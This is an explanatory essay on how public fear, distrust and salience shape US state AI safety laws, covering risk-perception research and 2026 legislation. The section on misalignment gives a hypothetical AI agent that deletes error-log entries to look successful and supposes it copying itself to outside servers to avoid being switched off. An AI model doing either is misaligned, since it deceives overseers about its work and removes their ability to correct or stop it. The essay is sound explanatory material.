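# How public distrust shapes which AI safety measures become law

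## What is meant by distrust, salience and an AI safety measure

Most American law on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the states. Congress has passed only narrow statutes, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove sexual images, real or faked, published without the subject's consent within 48 hours. State legislators, by contrast, introduced bills to regulate AI in nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a summary by a trade association of technology firms. Much of the public was uneasy at the time about AI and the companies that build it. People disagree about how far that unease shapes the laws, and about whether the laws address the dangers that specialists consider most serious.

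The AI laws that legislatures enact do not obviously match what people say they want. In a national poll reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten US adults wanted their government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Yet Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 14 state laws enacted in the first half of the year on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or confidant. Dozens of states have also acted against sexual images made or shared without consent. Only California, New York and Illinois have full safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These three laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, come closest to addressing the danger that people could one day be unable to correct or stop a powerful AI system.

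The phrase "human control" may explain part of the mismatch. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) discusses the same poll alongside the risk that powerful models could escape control and hurt humanity. But a respondent could just as well have been thinking of a doctor who checks a machine's diagnosis, and legislators have written that kind of control into law. Colorado now requires a qualified person to make the final decision when an AI system recommends that a health insurer deny coverage, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, a review of the year's bills by Engine, a lobby group for startups. The poll therefore shows broad support for the principle of human control, but not which danger people had in mind or how much they would give up to avoid it.

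### Fear, distrust and salience

Fear of a harm, distrust of AI companies, distrust of government, and salience are four separate attitudes, though commentators often treat them as one. Each can change without the others, and each could affect law differently.

Fear of a harm is fear of something specific, such as losing a job. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete. Answers like these measure perceived risk, which is how dangerous people judge something to be, whatever the actual rate of harm. A worker can have this fear while trusting AI companies completely, since the fear makes most sense if the products work as well as the companies promise.

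Distrust is the expectation that an actor or a technology will not behave as one's interests require. A parent who assumes that a chatbot company will put revenue ahead of a child's welfare distrusts the company, even without knowing what harm might result. Polls tend to measure distrust indirectly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how such AI develops. The companies developing it came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. This is only rough evidence of distrust, because someone could think a company honest and still not want it to decide alone. People can also distrust the technology itself. In a YouGov poll, 73 percent of Americans said they would not trust AI to make ethical decisions.

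Distrust of government concerns the proposed remedy. In a Fox News poll, 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and CBS News found similar doubts among majorities of every age group, with Republicans roughly divided. These answers are compatible with the high place that regulators took in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, because a person may prefer that a regulator make the decisions rather than a company and still expect the regulator to do the job badly. It is hard to predict what such a person wants from a legislature. It might be a stricter agency, or a right to sue that does not depend on an agency.

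Salience is how much people think about an issue and how much it affects their votes. Pollsters can easily misjudge it, because asking about AI makes respondents think about AI. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), nearly all adults gave an answer when asked which party they agreed with on AI policy, including about half who chose neither party. But when registered voters were asked to name, unprompted, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, AI was not among the answers that reached 4 percent. Asking for a single issue can understate salience, because it leaves out voters' second and third choices. Still, the contrast shows how a large majority can hold an opinion that has little weight in an election.

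Politicians act on how salient they believe an issue is. Senior congressional staff who answered Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) in the spring each picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Six percent picked AI and data centres, while 93 percent picked inflation and the cost of living. Political scientists call the degree to which changes or differences in public opinion lead to changes or differences in law responsiveness. It is probably weaker where lawmakers believe that few votes depend on the issue, although a small group that cares intensely can make up for a large group that does not.

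### What counts as an AI safety measure

An AI safety measure, in the broad sense, is any legal duty meant to prevent harm from AI. Many researchers reserve the phrase "AI safety" for severe risks from advanced systems. The broad sense also covers a rule that a chatbot must tell users it is a machine, and using it avoids having to decide in advance which harms count. It excludes some AI laws, such as those Tennessee and Virginia passed in 2026 to commission studies, which impose no duty on anyone who builds or sells AI. The state's own purchasing and use of AI was the largest single topic among the 2025 bills that *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) describes. Some of those bills are safety measures, and others are closer to routine administration.

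Legislators have fairly few tools. The bluntest is a ban, such as Maine's 2026 prohibition of therapy chatbots. Disclosure rules allow a use but require the provider to tell people something about it. Washington, for example, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human. Age checks require the provider to establish whether a user is a child, by methods that range from asking for a date of birth to demanding proof of identity. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies common themes in the laws it compares, including disclosure, safeguards for minors, procedures for users in crisis and a prohibition on passing a chatbot off as a licensed professional.

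Safety testing affects more of a company's work. It requires a developer (the organisation that builds an AI system, as distinct from a deployer, which uses one in its business) to look for dangerous behaviour, ideally before release. Incident reporting requires a company to tell a regulator when something has gone wrong. California and New York require frontier developers to assess critical risks, a duty close to testing, and to report critical safety incidents. How much a regulator learns depends on how the law defines an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report incidents, yet OpenAI left one May 2026 incident unreported. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty partly explains this.

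In an outside audit, a third party checks a company's safety practices. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of safety practices for frontier models (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The companies arrange these audits themselves, so the audits' value will depend heavily on how independent an auditor can be of its client.

Liability makes a company pay after harm has occurred, and the threat of paying is supposed to make the company careful beforehand. Oregon's 2026 chatbot law lets individuals sue, which is known as a private right of action. Colorado's new general AI law leaves enforcement to the state attorney general alone.

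*The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance practices, describes licensing as a requirement that an organisation, or even a single training run (the computation that produces a model), be approved in advance by a regulatory body. The United States has no comprehensive licensing scheme for frontier AI, and according to LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, creating one would probably require substantial new legislation.

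One can infer little about the harm a law addresses from the instrument it uses. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes a public archive of AI laws and policies that therefore labels harms separately from what it calls governance strategies. For example, California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, and the Illinois law both require independent audits. California's auditors will check how companion chatbots protect children (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*), while those in Illinois will examine the makers of frontier models. A tally of audit laws would group the two together, so to judge coverage, meaning whether and in how much detail a law addresses a given risk, one has to read what the audit is for.

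### How a state bill becomes law

A bill begins when a legislator introduces it in one chamber of the state legislature (every state except Nebraska has two). The chamber's leaders refer it to a committee, and many bills go no further, often because the chair never calls a vote. If the committee approves the bill, usually with amendments, the full chamber votes on it, and the second chamber then follows similar steps. Both chambers must agree on one text before it reaches the governor, who can sign it, veto it or, in most states, let it become law without a signature. Legislators can override a veto, typically with a two-thirds majority. A bill can also fail because the session ends before the process is complete. On average, less than 15 percent of the bills introduced by state lawmakers become law, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, so a low success rate for AI bills is not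 by itself evidence of special resistance. Some news reports confusingly say a bill has "passed" when only one chamber has voted or the governor may still veto it.

Amendments are harder to notice than vetoes and may matter more, since a bill can keep its title and lose most of its substance. Connecticut's legislators failed twice to pass a broad AI bill, then passed a narrower one in 2026. It protects frontier developers' employees who report wrongdoing, but it does not require the developers to assess risks or report incidents. Governors also bargain over the text of bills. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier-model law, on the condition that an amendment would make it nearly identical to California's.

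A bill's fate can change after a governor vetoes or signs it. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, and the legislature passed a different version the next year. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI act in 2024, but legislators delayed it and a court paused its enforcement. In May 2026, before the act had taken effect, the state replaced it with a law focused on notice and disclosure.

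A federal rule can also override or forbid state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by statute because, under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails where the two conflict. A president cannot repeal a state law by decree, so President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws relied on indirect pressure. It created a task force to challenge such laws in court and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous.

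### Misalignment, loss of control and the people who study them

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, to keep an online payment service free of errors. During training, the agent earned approval whenever the error log was short, so it learned to delete entries from the log, and customers' payments keep failing. This is an example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and it need not have any ill will.

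So far the engineers can fix the problem by switching the agent off, restoring the log and training a replacement. Loss of control is the situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Here, that would happen if the agent had copied itself to servers outside the company, so that cutting off its access no longer stopped it. Copying itself would help the agent keep the log short, which it cannot do once it is switched off, but it takes much more skill and access than deleting log entries. A chatbot with no connection to other computers could be badly misaligned without posing this problem.

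Catastrophic risk, the chance of very large harm such as mass deaths, overlaps with both ideas but is broader than either. For example, a person who uses a perfectly obedient model to make a biological weapon creates a catastrophic risk without any misalignment. Laws set different thresholds for it. California's frontier-model law, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan summarise it, concerns single incidents that kill more than fifty people or cause more than one billion dollars in damage.

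Surveys usually define an AI expert as someone who studies or builds AI professionally. Researchers often find these experts among the authors and speakers at AI conferences, so their samples include specialists in medical imaging and robotics as well as people who work on chatbots. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and on detecting when they do not. Most would qualify as AI experts, but they make up only a small minority of that group.

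The two groups are likely to rank risks differently. People who already believe that misalignment could be disastrous are more likely to choose alignment research as a career, so alignment researchers' greater concern partly reflects who enters the field. But they also study the evidence for a living, while a robotics specialist may never have read it. The groups may also have different systems in mind. Alignment researchers often reason about models more capable than today's, while people who build products tend to think first of faults in what is already on sale. An outsider can't tell from any of this whose ranking is right. Technical skill of either kind also doesn't make someone an authority on every harm from AI. For example, psychologists are at least as qualified as engineers to judge how a companion chatbot affects a lonely teenager.

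There are three competing views of how public attitudes affect AI law. The first is that public fear follows vivid, widely reported harms and leads legislators to focus on the wrong risks. The second is that the public has sound reasons to distrust AI companies, and that any safety law would have little chance of passing without that distrust. The third is that lawmakers and organised interests, such as companies, unions and advocacy groups, decide what the laws contain, and that public opinion has little influence on the details.

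## The view that public fear steers law to the wrong risks

People who think public fear misdirects AI law claim that legislators act on the dangers that alarm the public, and that more serious dangers get less legislation as a result. The evidence for both claims comes mostly from older disputes over nuclear power, pesticides and chemical waste, where researchers have had decades to compare what people feared with what harmed them.

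### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to measure what makes people tolerate some hazards and demand protection from others. In their approach, called the psychometric paradigm, participants rate how risky each hazard on a list is, then rate it on other scales, such as whether people take it on voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how well scientists understand it. The researchers average the answers for each hazard and check which scales rise and fall together. For example, people tend to call the same hazards uncontrollable and deadly.

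Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then replaces the many overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions. With two dimensions, it approximates the average rating of hazard h on scale s, measured from that scale's mean, as

a(s) × D(h) + b(s) × U(h)

Here D(h) and U(h) are two scores for the hazard, while a(s) and b(s) measure how strongly the scale reflects each score. Researchers call D dread because the scales for lack of control, fatal consequences and potential for catastrophe weigh heavily in it. They call U unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, because novelty, delayed effects and poor understanding weigh heavily in it.

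Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) compared how laypeople and specialists ranked 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while 15 risk-assessment specialists put it 20th. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but the League's members ranked them 22nd and the specialists 7th. The specialists' rankings roughly followed the annual deaths from each hazard, while the laypeople's followed how much they dreaded it. Nuclear power had one of the worst scores on every unwelcome characteristic.

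These were small groups, but researchers have since applied the method to many other hazards. Slovic also found that people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. If legislators follow these preferences, they will regulate reactors heavily and X-rays lightly, regardless of how many people each kills. Slovic did not conclude that laypeople were simply mistaken, and those who think public distrust of AI is reasonable draw on the same research.

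### How alarm spreads

Dread may explain why a person reacts strongly to hearing about a waste dump, but not why millions of people start to worry about the same dump in the same year. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, attribute this shared worry to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Talking about a danger makes examples of it easier to recall. The danger then seems more likely, so more people talk about it and press officials to act. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

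Two motives keep a cascade going. People who know little about a danger treat other people's apparent belief in it as evidence, and by repeating the belief they give others a reason to accept it. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or pretend to agree, because doubting looks callous. Each of these people may be acting sensibly, but together they remove doubts from public discussion, and a false belief can then spread as easily as a true one. Activists, companies and officials sometimes try to start a cascade on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who do "availability entrepreneurs".

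Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste in the canal, then sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. The area became a neighbourhood with a school and a playground. After several wet years the canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears about their health. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump, but in early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that these levels posed no threat.

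Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, read the newspaper stories that June and went door to door with a petition. The local health department gave out figures without explaining them, and frightened residents relied on one another instead. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to temporarily move pregnant women and children under two out of the area. Gibbs and her neighbours took this to mean that everyone was in danger. The governor, who faced a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families at the state's expense.

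By then, people who questioned the evidence risked being accused of a cover-up. In May 1980 *The New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that reported chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. That same month President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. By the end of the year Congress had passed the Superfund law, which pays for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Scientists later discredited the leaked study, and follow-up studies by the state's health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Kuran and Sunstein argue that governments could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less money by encouraging better diets and more exercise.

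The case shows how alarm can speed up a law, but it is weaker evidence that alarm alone produced one. The EPA was drafting legislation on waste sites before the panic, although Kuran and Sunstein believe the publicity was crucial to its passage. They chose their examples to illustrate the theory, so the examples cannot show how often cascades mislead lawmakers. They also accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. Public concern can also surge without a cascade, as when millions of people hear about a plane crash and each independently decides that flying is dangerous. They are using the availability heuristic, but they are not reacting to one another's fear.

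Frightened people may also ignore how likely a harm is, a tendency Sunstein (2002) examined in *Probability Neglect*. If the same harm becomes ten times as likely, the expected loss is ten times as large, so a person should pay roughly ten times as much to remove the risk. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) described the cancer risk from arsenic in water to participants in vivid terms, and found that they would pay no more to eliminate a risk ten times as high. In another experiment, the price at which people would accept a painful but harmless electric shock was the same whether the shock had a 1 percent chance of happening or was certain.

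Sunstein and Zeckhauser think governments make the same mistake, because officials are human and respond to public pressure. They support this claim with cases such as shark attacks, terrorism and Love Canal, which are weaker evidence than they have about individuals. Neglecting probability can also make people worry too little. Sunstein points out that people sometimes treat a risk as nonexistent even though it is far from trivial over a lifetime.

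### The EPA's ranking of its own risks

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, extended the argument to the agencies that carry out the laws. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he described how public alarm about a substance leads Congress to order an agency to act on it. The agency faces uncertain science and makes cautious assumptions, which produce high estimates of the risk, and news of those estimates alarms the public further. Over time, the agency's agenda comes to reflect past scares, and it may spend heavily on removing the last traces of one pollutant while a larger danger gets little attention. Breyer wanted a small group of civil servants, insulated from this pressure, to compare risks across government.

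The EPA had by then made such a comparison for its own field. In 1986 its head, Lee Thomas, asked a task force of about 75 agency managers and experts to compare the problems the EPA dealt with. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, described the results in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). The group divided the agency's work into 31 problems and assessed each for four kinds of harm: cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and harm to welfare, such as damage to materials. It ranked the problems roughly within each kind and did not try to combine the four rankings. The EPA published the report, *Unfinished Business*, in February 1987.

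Allen compared these rankings with Roper Organization polls conducted between 1984 and 1986. The two matched on some problems and differed sharply on others.

| Problem | EPA task force | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | High |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | High |
| Pesticide residues in food | High to medium | Medium |
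| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low |

The agency's priorities and legal powers were closer to public opinion than to the experts' ranking. Waste was the clearest case. Seventy-six percent of the people Roper interviewed called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. The task force agreed that some sites were very dangerous but ranked the problem lower because relatively few people lived near them.

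Allen thought the difference arose partly because the task force had studied data that most people had never seen. He also thought the experts added up harm across the country, while the public cared about who had imposed a risk and whether anyone could avoid it. A waste dump has an owner to blame and brings its neighbours no obvious benefit, whereas indoor air pollution comes from familiar products that people find useful.

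Global warming is the most instructive case for AI. Allen argued that the public ranked it low because its consequences lay in the future and beyond ordinary experience, its causes were diffuse, and few people knew much about it. He expected concern to rise as more people learned of it. The experts ranked it high because of the harm it could do worldwide, before most of that harm had happened.

*Unfinished Business* is the best precedent for the view that fear misdirects law, but it has a serious weakness because the task force estimated the risk that remained under existing controls. According to a summary in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, the report includes the caveat that some problems may be low-risk because of the agency's attention. A low ranking may therefore mean that a law is working. For the same reason, a count of AI laws cannot show that legislators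 chose the wrong target unless one also knows how much harm there would be without those laws.

It is also hard to tell why the agency's priorities matched public opinion. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, blamed detailed statutes, bureaucratic habits and poor data as well as political and public pressure. However, statutes can preserve public fears from the past. Thomas complained that recent laws set deadlines for particular tasks, which took away the agency's freedom to start with the greatest risks. The agency's priorities may also have partly shaped public opinion. The polls date from several years after Superfund, and an agency that spends years cleaning up waste sites also teaches the public that they are important.

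Public alarm sometimes led lawmakers to serious problems. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) lists lead in the blood of millions of children and smog, as well as abandoned drums of hazardous waste, among the problems behind more than a dozen major federal laws.

### What the view predicts about AI

The closest AI counterpart to the task force's ranking is MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which 272 experts judged how severe various risks could become. To test whether fear leads lawmakers to depart from such a ranking, a researcher must first specify what kind of laws fear would produce.

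If the theory of availability cascades is right, AI laws should concentrate on harms with identifiable victims, and legislators should pass them soon after widely reported cases. Laws that protect children should be especially common because, as Kuran and Sunstein observe, no politician wants a reputation for being soft on dangers to children. They describe a 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. An environmental group calculated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. The EPA later estimated one in 250,000, but by then growers in Washington State alone had lost at least $125 million and the manufacturer had stopped selling Alar in the United States.

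If this view is right, lawmakers will pass few laws on unprecedented risks, however seriously experts take them, until a focusing event (a sudden and widely reported harm) puts the problem on their agenda. States have passed far more laws on companion chatbots than on frontier models. This fits the view but doesn't prove it, since legislators might also prefer chatbot laws because they are easier to write or have weaker opponents.

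Some advocates of AI safety measures accept most of this account. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction showed the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives.

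Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with the case of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. Web searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero until stories about suicides linked to AI spread in late August 2025. A parent can easily imagine losing a child, and the researchers add that the availability heuristic leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They recommend that campaigners use this focus to build support for broader safety measures rather than try to correct it. However, their test measured reactions to messages, so it does not show what legislators will pass.

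They also discuss an awkward counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy although no full nuclear war had ever happened. They answer that viewers had seen images of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any catastrophe resembles something that people remember. By the same reasoning, a pandemic started with AI's help would resemble COVID-19, while loss of control has no close parallel outside fiction. If availability decides what becomes law, legislators would deal with biological weapons more readily than with loss of control.

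Critics of regulation use the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion about which fears are mistaken. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote an introduction to Kuran and Sunstein's article, *Availability Cascades*, in which he calls such cascades the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he described the alarm about AI as a moral panic and rejected the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity. On this view, a law on catastrophic risk would be a typical product of a cascade, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues think the public overlooks catastrophic risk. Evidence about how fear spreads can't settle this disagreement, which depends on how dangerous advanced AI is.

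News coverage is one way to check which risks people hear about. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries, including the United States and Britain. They used a language model to find the articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common. Right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to malicious use, while left-leaning ones gave most attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm.

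Risks from human-computer interaction, which include overreliance and emotional dependence on AI, received less coverage. Yet companion chatbots became one of the most active subjects of state law by 2026. The sample ends before the Raine case became news and excludes paywalled articles, so it can't show what legislators were reading when they wrote those laws. But it does suggest that the total volume of coverage doesn't reliably predict what will become law. That is consistent with the theory of availability cascades, in which a few memorable stories can matter more than thousands of others.

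A larger difficulty is that Slovic's psychometric research itself suggests the public would strongly demand AI regulation, whereas the theory of availability predicts neglect. An AI catastrophe would be uncontrollable, deadly, new and poorly understood, which gives it much the same profile as nuclear power. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues published their first results in 1978, a year before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, so people can dread a technology before it has caused a famous disaster in their own country.

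Studies of AI offer some evidence of this difficulty. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), drawing on earlier research, describes AI as typically novel and perceived as hard to control, two traits associated with higher perceived risk. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital hazards, including malware and identity theft. Only generative AI scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity.

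The same workers nevertheless rated generative AI among the least risky of the seven. Perceived risk rose with dread for every hazard but was only weakly related to unfamiliarity. The workers may also have found AI useful, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that people in several fields tend to see useful technologies as safer. They were rating tools like ChatGPT in a list of online threats, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would judge an AI system that no one could switch off.

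Dread and unfamiliarity may also not be the right dimensions for AI. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, an analysis of American attitudes to COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, found that the standard scales did not always separate into these two. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns over AI and found one dominant factor, meaning that people who worried more about one harm tended to worry more about the others. This result is compatible with Slovic's, because it compares people, whereas the classic method compares hazards. But it weakens the argument that fear leads legislators to act on particular AI harms, because a general unease about AI could support a law on almost any of them.

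The two predictions about catastrophic risk are compatible if dread determines how people answer when a pollster describes a catastrophe, while availability determines how much they think about the issue otherwise, and so how many of them press for a law. If so, the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois are the hardest cases for the view, since legislators passed them before any AI system had caused a catastrophe. Either dread was enough to get them passed without a disaster, or someone other than a frightened public put the issue on the agenda.

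## The view that public distrust is reasonable and makes safety law possible

People who defend public distrust of AI companies make two separate claims. The first is that ordinary people judge risk reasonably, because they consider things that a count of deaths leaves out. The second is that legislators would rarely impose costs on a powerful industry unless many voters distrusted it. Someone who thinks the public is badly wrong about AI could still welcome this distrust because it helps get laws passed.

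### What a death count leaves out

Suppose mountaineering and a factory each kill ten people a year. The mountaineers chose to climb and can turn back, but the people living downwind of the factory never agreed to the risk, can't escape it without moving and get none of the profit. Many people would want the government to deal with the factory first, even knowing that the death tolls are equal, whereas a regulator who counted only deaths would treat the two alike.

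Slovic drew a similar conclusion from his comparison of laypeople and specialists. He accepted that laypeople sometimes lack information, but argued that their idea of risk is richer than the specialists' and includes legitimate concerns that specialists tend to omit. AI raises such concerns. When an insurer uses an AI system to deny claims, for example, the patient did not choose the system, usually can't see how it works, and is harmed by its errors while the insurer keeps the savings.

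Slovic later joined the law professor Dan Kahan and two others in reviewing Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005), which argued for giving more authority over risk to experts who would weigh costs against benefits and whom politicians could not easily pressure. Their review, *Fear of Democracy* (2005), called his account of the public the "irrational weigher" model, because in it people try to weigh risks and get the sums wrong. The review proposed a "cultural evaluator" instead, whose view of a risk reflects the kind of society they want. Kahan's *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005) gave gun control as an example. On his account, egalitarians want stricter gun laws mainly because they dislike what guns stand for, and less because they are convinced that the laws would save lives. Experts may know more about how many people guns kill, but that does not make them better qualified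 to say which vision of society the law should express.

Sunstein replied that a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their factual blunders. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular views of risk as faulty reasoning. But one opinion can contain both a value and a blunder. A parent may greatly overestimate the chance that a chatbot will drive a child to suicide, and also object to a company trying out a product on children without asking their parents. Correct figures should weaken the belief but not the objection, so one way to tell values from blunders is to give people the figures and see whether they still want a proposed law.

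Kahan also had doubts about letting law follow public attitudes. He argued that some people support drug laws largely because the laws mark drug users as deviant. Such attitudes may be unjust even if they are not irrational, and the dry language of cost-benefit analysis might keep disputes over them out of the law. He said he was "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether this was a good enough reason to accept Sunstein's proposal.

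The cultural theory fits AI less well than it fits guns. It is meant to explain why people with different values disagree about a risk, and Americans disagree relatively little about regulating AI. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. Party is only a rough guide to values, and people can distrust AI for different reasons. But the theory is more useful here as a general defence of lay judgment than as an explanation of Americans' views on AI.

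### Why trust is hard to rebuild

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news events at a nuclear power plant near their homes and rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news, a pattern he called the asymmetry principle. The only good news that raised trust substantially was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had received legal authority to shut the plant down if they believed it was unsafe.

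*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same imbalance in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, suggest that people's reactions to news depend on both whether it is good or bad and how much they already trusted the industry. Someone who already trusts a company may dismiss a bad report. These studies used questionnaires and did not follow trust through real events, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

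Slovic concluded that conflicts over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality. He thought they were made worse by social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust. If he is right, AI companies can't expect to win the public over with a good record alone, because news outlets will report a single concealed failure but not a year in which a model harms nobody. The students' response to the citizens' board suggests that people are more willing to trust a company when someone else can stop it.

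### When a company knows more than the public

Distrust can also come from sound reasoning about incentives. In *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* (2026), Trooper Sanders, who runs a nonprofit that promotes AI safety in the states, argues that people are not wrong to worry. Frontier companies are under pressure to turn research and huge investments into revenue, which is in tension with spending on safety. The companies also know far more than their customers about how their models behave.

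An assurance of safety is worth little under these conditions, because a company would give it whether or not it was true. Suppose that 70 percent of new models are safe and that every company calls its model safe. The announcement then carries no information, and the chance that any given model is safe is still 70 percent. Now suppose an outside audit passes 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones. The chance that a model which passes is safe becomes

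(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 0.92

A person who ignores the announcement but believes the audit is reasoning correctly, even if the company happens to be honest.

This argument has limits, because companies do not always benefit from haste. They lose money and customers when their products cause a scandal, though this deters them less when the harm falls on outsiders or comes years later. Indiscriminate public distrust also leaves careful developers with no reward for their care. The argument is therefore a stronger case for laws that let outsiders check a company's claims than for general hostility to AI.

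### Distrust as a counterweight to industry

Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $20 million each and would be worth one dollar to each of 200 million people. The benefits are twice the costs. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator over a dollar. Those who defend distrust on political grounds think it can correct this imbalance, because voters who distrust the industry may punish a politician for siding with it even if they never work out what a particular rule is worth.

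According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a small group of AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, became a target of industry spending when he ran for Congress. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), he wrote that the founders of Leading the Future, a political committee funded by technology investors and executives, wanted to "make an example" of him. He feared that other politicians would then avoid the subject, and argued that people could counter organised money only by organising themselves.

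Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that the political risk for leaders now lies in "ignoring the public demand for safeguards." Earlier that year, he predicted in Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026) that worries about jobs and children's safety would eventually create momentum for Congress to act.

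Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further after the midterms, writing in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Americans no longer want AI companies to "set the rules and grade their own homework." She called safety and transparency requirements "table stakes," though they had once seemed the most that supporters could hope for from a Republican Congress. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, warned in its April 2026 memo that any lawmaker aligned with the industry was "on the wrong side of public opinion."

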